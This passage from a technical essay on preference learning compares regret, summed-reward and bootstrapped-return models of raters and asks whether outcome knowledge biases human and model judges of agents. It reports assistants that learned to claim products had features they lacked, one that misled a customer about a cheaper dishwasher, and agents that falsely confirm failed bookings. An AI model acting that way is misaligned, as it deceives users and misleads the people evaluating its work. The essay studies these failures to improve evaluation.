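The score of a clip is therefore $\alpha$ times the sum of the log-probabilities that the policy assigns to the clip's actions, with later steps discounted. Training adjusts the policy until these scores fit the labels. Hejna and colleagues prove that training on unlimited regret labels produces the optimal policy.

With a prize of 11 in the coin-flip problem, the learned policy gambles 62 per cent of the time if $\alpha$ is 1 and 99 per cent if $\alpha$ is 0.1. The method also prevents the endless waiting described above. The probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, so the learner can't raise every score by the same amount.

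The method is more vulnerable to the other two problems. With noiseless outcome labels, the policy gambles half the time, whatever the prize is. If the odds change, the designer needs new labels, because there is no reward function from which to work out a new policy.

Hejna and colleagues tested contrastive preference learning on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with labels based on estimated regret. They mainly compared it with a method that treated the same labels as judgments of summed reward, the mistake Knox and colleagues had analysed, and then applied reinforcement learning. When each clip appeared in only one comparison and the learner received exact positions, contrastive preference learning did better in five of the six tasks. When the learner received images instead, the two methods performed about equally on most tasks. Contrastive preference learning trained 1.6 times as fast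 and used less than a quarter as many parameters. This fits the theory that the misreading usually makes learning less efficient rather than unsuccessful, but the two methods differ in too many ways to isolate its effect.

With human labels, contrastive preference learning scored higher than the method based on summed reward on one set of recordings of a simulated hopping robot (109.1 against 88.6), but lower on one set for a walking robot (48.3 against 71.6). Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking labels didn't follow regret, because a single person had produced them with rules planned in advance.

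Later papers have built on this approach. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses it to learn safe behaviour from recorded data. So does *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), which acknowledges that reading regret labels as summed reward would also preserve an optimal policy, but chooses this approach to avoid the reinforcement learning stage. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* scores a language model's responses by negative regret, arguing that people compare a response with better ones they can imagine.

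Cho and colleagues object that Hejna and colleagues treat the optimal advantage and the regret of the policy that produced the clip as the same quantity. The optimal advantage assumes perfect play after the action, whereas the regret also includes the mistakes this policy can be expected to make later.

### Raters who are wrong about the odds

Regret methods assume that the rater's view of the odds is correct. Suppose the prize is 9 and the rater believes that the coin wins 60 per cent of the time, so gambling seems worth $0.6 \times 9 - 0.4 \times 10 = 1.4$. A learner that assumes regret and knows the true odds and the other two rewards infers a prize of 12.8, and the agent gambles.

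This is another form of the changed-odds problem, because the labels are right for the world the rater imagines but the agent acts in a different one.

Marklund and Van Roy aim to separate what raters want from what they believe. The score they prefer, the bootstrapped return mentioned earlier, uses the rater's own estimate $V$ of the future:

$$\text{bootstrapped return}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V(s_n)$$

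The learner fits $r$ and $V$ as two separate functions, and the agent then uses only $r$. Marklund and Van Roy justify the model with two axioms:

- Some reward function represents the rater's preferences between lotteries over endless runs, in the sense that the rater prefers the lottery with the higher expected total in the long run.
- The rater prefers one clip to another exactly when they would prefer the endless future they imagine following it. The imagined policy and odds can be wrong, but the long-run share of time in each state must not depend on the starting point.

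The theorem states that, under these axioms, some pair of functions $r$ and $V$ explains all the rater's preferences between clips, and that in any such pair, $r$ represents what the rater really wants. The rater's beliefs affect $V$, but in the reward function constructed for the proof, they only subtract the same constant from the reward at every step. In an endless task, that constant lowers the average reward of all policies equally.

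We can test this on the rater who overestimates the odds. Suppose the game restarts after each round and all rounds take equally long, so that the second axiom holds. Some clips end while the coin is in the air, and others include the payout. To this rater, a clip that ends with the coin in the air is worth 1.4 more than a safe clip that ends at the same point. A clip that includes a win is worth 9 more than a complete safe round, and one that includes a loss is worth 10 less. The learner can therefore assign 1.4 to the value of having the coin in the air, and 9 and −10 to the rewards. For an agent that plans with these rewards and a fair coin, gambling is worth −0.5, so the agent plays safe.

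The rater's false belief does no harm here, because it affects only the clips that end before the result. The learner still has to infer the sizes of the rewards from nearly unanimous labels. Marklund and Van Roy's theorem works without noisy labels but requires very long clips, in which different mixtures of wins and losses serve as lotteries.

A test of the method used two simulated raters who wanted a robot to reach a corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One of them wrongly believed the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing clips that end in the same state made learning faster, because the two estimates of the future cancel out.

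Marklund and Van Roy also work out which combinations of rater and learner lead to the right goal with unlimited data. The table gives their conclusions.

| Raters judge by | Learner assumes summed reward | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
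| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The second row holds only while the odds stay the same, as the changed coin shows. The third row shows a limit on the method's main advantage. The method keeps a rater's false beliefs out of the learned reward only if the rater judges what happened and where it led. If the rater judges decisions, those beliefs enter the reward under all three models. Judging by outcomes is a bias when the question is how well somebody decided, but outcome judgments are more useful as labels when the rater doesn't know the odds.

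Assmus and colleagues also use expected future results, but they assume that the rater understands what the policy will lead to, which the rater in this example does not. Marklund and Van Roy avoid that assumption, but their rater has fixed beliefs. A real rater who sees a robot fall may revise their estimate of the danger, and so could value the same end state differently in the next comparison. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling these changes in belief as an extension.

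The evidence from human raters doesn't yet favour the bootstrapped return. Knox and colleagues tested a version that uses optimal values on their delivery-van labels, and the regret model did as well or better. That task had no random outcomes and the raters had learned its rules, so any advantages of the bootstrapped return were unlikely to show.

### Collecting both kinds of label

A designer could also ask for both judgments, because each can give a limit on the reward that the other does not. In the lottery example, the outcome label ranks winning above not buying, so the prize must exceed the ticket's price of 2 dollars. The decision label marks buying the ticket as a mistake, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of the prize must be worth less than 2 dollars, which puts the prize below 2,000 dollars.

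The learner would fit one reward function to both sets of answers, with a different score for each:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = \text{loss}_{\text{outcome}}(\hat r) + \text{loss}_{\text{decision}}(\hat r)$$

The first term could use the change in expected return, and the second could use regret. The successor-feature method already estimates the values needed to compute both.

This combination can solve the changed-odds problem. Take the fair coin with a prize of 11 again, with the safe reward at 0. Enough decision labels show that the gamble leads by 0.5, so $w + l = 1$. Suppose 100 outcome labels all favour winning over playing safe. A reward for winning below about 3.5 would produce such a unanimous result less than 5 per cent of the time, so the learner can be fairly confident that $w$ is at least 3.5. If the chance of winning now falls to 10 per cent, the gamble is worth

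$$0.1\,w + 0.9\,(1 - w) = 0.9 - 0.8\,w$$

which is at most −1.9. The agent should refuse, although the learner still doesn't know the size of the prize. Decision labels alone would allow $w = 0.5$, and outcome labels alone would allow a prize large enough to justify the bet.

The method depends on raters answering the question they are asked, and changing the question had no clear effect in the tunnel experiment. If raters answered both questions with outcome judgments, the fair gamble and the safe action would look equally good in the decision labels. The agent would still refuse the gamble with the bad coin, but it could also turn down a fair-coin gamble with a prize of 1,000.

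## Language-model assistants and agents: rating before or after the outcome is known

Chance hardly matters when a rater compares two finished chatbot replies to the same prompt. The state is the conversation so far, and an action adds text to the end of it. An action in a given state always leads to the same next state, so every luck term is zero. The model picks its words partly at random, but that randomness belongs to its policy. A model that guesses a date correctly is lucky in a looser sense, but the same guess would be right every time.

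An agent that works over many turns also receives text it didn't write. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a run as alternating actions and observations, where an observation may be the output of a program the model has written. The same program normally gives the same output, so chance hardly affects what a maths agent with a code interpreter observes. But a web search, an unreliable website or another person can give a different response each time. The result can also depend on someone else, as in the customer conversations considered in *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), where a purchase or a resolved complaint becomes visible only after the customer's next message.

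### A careless refund that turns out well

Suppose a customer asks a support agent for a refund, and 80 per cent of such orders qualify. A careful agent checks the order's record and follows it, but the record is wrong 2 per cent of the time. A careless agent refunds every order without checking. Handling a request correctly is worth 1 point, refusing a valid request −1, and refunding an order that doesn't qualify −10. The table shows what happens when both agents handle the same request. All the numbers are invented.

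| Order | Record | Chance | Careful agent | Careless agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifies | Right | 78.4% | 1 | 1 |
| Qualifies | Wrong | 1.6% | −1 | 1 |
| Doesn't qualify | Right | 19.6% | 1 | −10 |
| Doesn't qualify | Wrong | 0.4% | −10 | −10 |

The careful agent averages 0.92 points and the careless one −1.2, so skipping the check has a regret of about 2.12 whatever the outcome. The careless agent looks better in only 1.6 per cent of requests. A more common problem is that both agents get the same result, which happens 79 per cent of the time. With the usual logistic noise, a rater who judges results prefers the careful agent in 59 per cent of comparisons, compared with 89 per cent for a rater who judges decisions.

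Rating by results still favours the careful agent here, but a minor consideration such as speed can reverse that. If a rater never errs and picks the quicker run whenever the results are equal, the careless agent wins 80 per cent of comparisons.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested whether a language model acting as a judge notices this kind of shortcut. A program produced 100 correct runs at a simulated support desk and 300 runs with one inserted fault, such as a refund without the eligibility check. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A model with 14 billion parameters that read only the request and the reply flagged 34 to 76 per cent of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so these rates are not evidence that it detected the faults. When the same model read every step with instructions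 to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

The instructions also affected the results. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, it flagged these faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than the matching correct ones. When it was told to check each step, the difference was 100 points. But the step-checking judge caught only 18 per cent of the faults in which the agent made up a promise to the customer, so checking the steps was no substitute for checking the reply.

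Mohammadi's support desk is deterministic, so a shortcut on a given request either always spoils the result or never does. The experiment shows that a judge can miss bad work behind a good result, but it doesn't show how a judge reacts when the same shortcut sometimes works and sometimes fails. No published study appears to have measured how luck affects human or model raters' comparisons of language-model agents.

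Many agents learn from results alone. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), tests of the final state give a reward of 0 or 1, whatever path the agent took. Averaged over many runs, this reward would rank the two refund agents correctly, at 0.98 and 0.80. But a wrong refund gets the same reward as a wrong refusal. The judge model in *AJ-Bench* (2026) is prompted to consider whether the steps are logical, but its final verdict is only whether the run completed the task.

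### When raters do worse without the outcome

Hiding results from raters can also backfire. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes runs in which an agent narrates a plan and ends with a polished confirmation even though the booking failed. A judge who can't see whether the booking exists may give such a run full credit.

A user who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation can only predict where its advice will lead, and that prediction depends partly on what the chatbot said. Training on these ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for raising false hopes. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a model simulates what the user does with the advice and what happens as a result. The rater sees this simulated outcome before giving feedback.

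The main test uses a shopping assistant. A customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the features of the three products on offer. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying a product without the feature has a utility of −1. The utility of buying a product with the feature is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the outcomes and chose the better conversation in each pair, which gave 10,000 comparisons for training.

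When trained on feedback given before the outcome, an assistant based on Llama-2-7B learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Its average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' utility averaged −0.71. When the feedback was given after a simulated outcome, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility was higher, at 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two assistants based on Llama-3-8B. The participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return it.

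| Measure | Trained on feedback before the outcome | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The regret rate is unrelated to regret as a preference model. People couldn't tell the assistants apart until they learned the outcome, which is strong evidence that ratings can mislead when consequences are hidden. The evidence that hindsight improves training is less direct, because a model supplied the training labels. In a separate check, the model's choice between two shops matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, but with so few scenarios the true agreement rate could still be as low as about 70 per cent.

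Raters who know how a single purchase turned out can also miss deception. In one case, an assistant trained on such ratings told a customer that a 950-dollar dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a 770-dollar model had them too. The customer got the feature they wanted, so they had no reason to complain.

The outcomes in this shop were mostly fair evidence of how good the advice was, because whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on luck after the sale, and the chatbot usually knew the answer. Outcome bias becomes a danger when the consequences are random, a case that Liang and colleagues didn't test.

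### Several continuations instead of one

Showing several possible outcomes could correct misled raters while making their ratings depend less on luck than showing only one. In one of the shop's examples, a $1,438 television has 8K resolution, and the description of a $1,010 one doesn't specify the resolution. If 30% of such unspecified sets have 8K, recommending the cheaper set has an average utility of −0.4, compared with 0.91 for the more expensive one.

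If the rater sees one simulated outcome, the reckless recommendation looks better 30 per cent of the time. If the rater sees three outcomes and compares the averages, it looks better only when the cheaper set has 8K in all three, which happens 2.7 per cent of the time.

Simulating a longer future doesn't have the same effect. Liang and colleagues prove that, as the simulated future gets longer, a logistic rater's answers approach those based on the complete returns of the two runs. Those returns still include luck. The method is meant to average over simulated outcomes, but averaging a rater's answers to single outcomes differs from comparing average outcomes, as the log-odds formula showed.

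Raters would also need to know what information the agent had when it acted, since a good decision can rest on a record that later turns out to be wrong. The simulator shouldn't rely on the agent's own claims, because the agent could then influence the simulator's predictions as it influences a customer's. Both runs should face the same simulated circumstances, so that any luck that affects them equally cancels out.

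A handful of continuations is too few to show rare failures reliably. A rater would need 14 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the careless refund agent make a wrong refund, and far more to see rarer failures. In such cases, telling the rater how often each result occurred is more practical. Alternatively, people could rate how good or bad each kind of result is, and a program could average those ratings over the continuations.

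All of this depends on a simulator with roughly correct odds. In the shop, using the small assistant itself as the simulator reduced the final utility only from 0.18 to 0.12. But checking a product against a requirement is much easier than predicting how often a customer will lie or a website will fail.

Researchers already score steps in mathematical reasoning by their continuations. Xiong and colleagues describe a method that lets the model finish a solution $N$ times from the same step:

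$$\text{score}(s,a) = \frac{\text{number of continuations with the right answer}}{N}$$

This estimates how good the step is, given how the model usually continues. A more generous variant gives a score of 1 if any continuation succeeds. It rewards luck, because with eight continuations, a step that leads to the right answer only 10 per cent of the time would get full marks 57 per cent of the time. *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) trains the model on the advantage of each step instead of on the final result.

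### The term that random observations leave behind

Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It scores a reply by how much more likely the trained model is to write it than a reference model, usually the model before this training. Xiong and colleagues extended the method to runs with tools. They derived the following expression for a run's utility $u$, which determines the rater's preference:

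$$u = \eta\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log\frac{\pi^*(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)} + V(s_1) + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\big[V(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}\,V(s_{h+1})\big]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\eta$ sets the penalty for departing from it. $V$ is the optimal value, including that penalty. Two runs from the same prompt have the same $V(s_1)$, so it cancels in the comparison. The last sum remains and is the luck term for a task in which all the reward arrives at the end.

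If the observations are deterministic, this sum is zero and only the log-probabilities remain. Xiong and colleagues train on the log-probabilities and leave out the tools' text, since the model didn't choose it. Training this way raised the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model from 77.5 to 83.9 per cent on a set of school maths problems. They emphasise that the loss is valid only for deterministic observations and would be biased in, for example, a conversation with a person. Their bound on the luck term doubles when a run has four times as many equally random turns.

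The example of the refund agents shows how large the bias can be. If we treat checking or skipping as a single choice, set $\eta$ to 1, and assume the reference model does each half the time, the best policy checks 89 per cent of the time. Training on outcome labels without the luck term produces a policy that checks only 59 per cent of the time.

This bias arises only if raters judge by results. If they judge the agent's decisions instead, the sum of log-probabilities is the right score even when observations are random, as in contrastive preference learning. Whether this loss suits an agent that deals with customers therefore depends on how its raters judge. The tunnel experiment could not determine this even for a simulated van.

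Xiong and colleagues suggest training a second network to estimate $V$, estimating the luck term from samples, and including that estimate as a margin in each comparison. They leave this to future work and acknowledge that it makes the distinction between direct preference optimisation and ordinary reinforcement learning less clear.

Some later methods avoid the problem by assumption or address a different one. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) assumes deterministic transitions, which is reasonable for running tests on a fixed codebase. *SDPO* (2025) trains agents for social conversations, where the other speaker is unpredictable. It compares segments of equal length so that a normalising constant cancels, but the agent can still get luckier replies in one segment than in the other. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) deliberately avoids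 modelling values, but the proposed correction would require modelling them.

### Whether model judges show outcome bias

Language models now do much of the judging, so it also matters how outcomes affect their ratings. The closest recent test concerns hindsight bias, the tendency to think a result was more predictable after learning that it happened. Outcome bias differs because it can affect a rating even when the judge knows the exact odds.

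Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to estimate the probability of everyday events. Some prompts revealed the outcome and asked what the model would have estimated without knowing it. Some of these also told the model to ignore the outcome. Because the models estimated probabilities rather than rating decisions, this design can't detect outcome bias. Jhang also cites a more relevant 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues, in which knowing the outcome shifted models' comparisons of clinical timelines.

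*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) uses a catalogue of judge biases that includes a related weakness. Model judges may overlook faulty reasoning if the final answer is correct. For example, someone who argues that 3.8 is larger than 3.11 because it has fewer digits is right by coincidence, although no random event was involved.

Researchers could easily test a model for outcome bias directly. They could take one agent transcript, state the odds of each result, write a lucky and an unlucky ending, and have the model rate each version in a separate call. Any consistent gap between the ratings would be outcome bias. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, the model couldn't remember its earlier rating. If the gap were large, a designer could remove the ending before asking the model to judge the decision.

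### Scoring decisions by their quality

If the ending is removed, something else has to be scored, and a model's general impression is a risky choice. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), a model judge ranked the advisory system with the worst decisions highest, because that system recommended too many interventions in fluent, confident prose. However, the paper measured decision quality against an idealised reference, not real results.

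*GroundEval* (2026) uses fixed rules instead of a model judge. It checks, among other things, whether the evidence behind an agent's answer was visible to the agent at the time. Such rules would catch the careless refund agent even when the order qualified.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, objects to scoring decisions by their outcomes and instead measures how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility, using the agent's own beliefs and values:

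$$P(\text{choice } i) = \frac{e^{\alpha\,\text{EU}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha\,\text{EU}_j}}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0, the agent chooses at random. The larger $\alpha$ is, the more reliably the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Helzner tried this on two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with insurance claims and with gambles on urns. In two of the four combinations of model and task, $\alpha$ changed detectably with the randomness setting used to generate the answers.

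The measure excludes luck, but it doesn't penalise false beliefs. A support agent that wrongly believes every order qualifies for a refund has no reason to check the record, so it can always skip the check and still get a high score.
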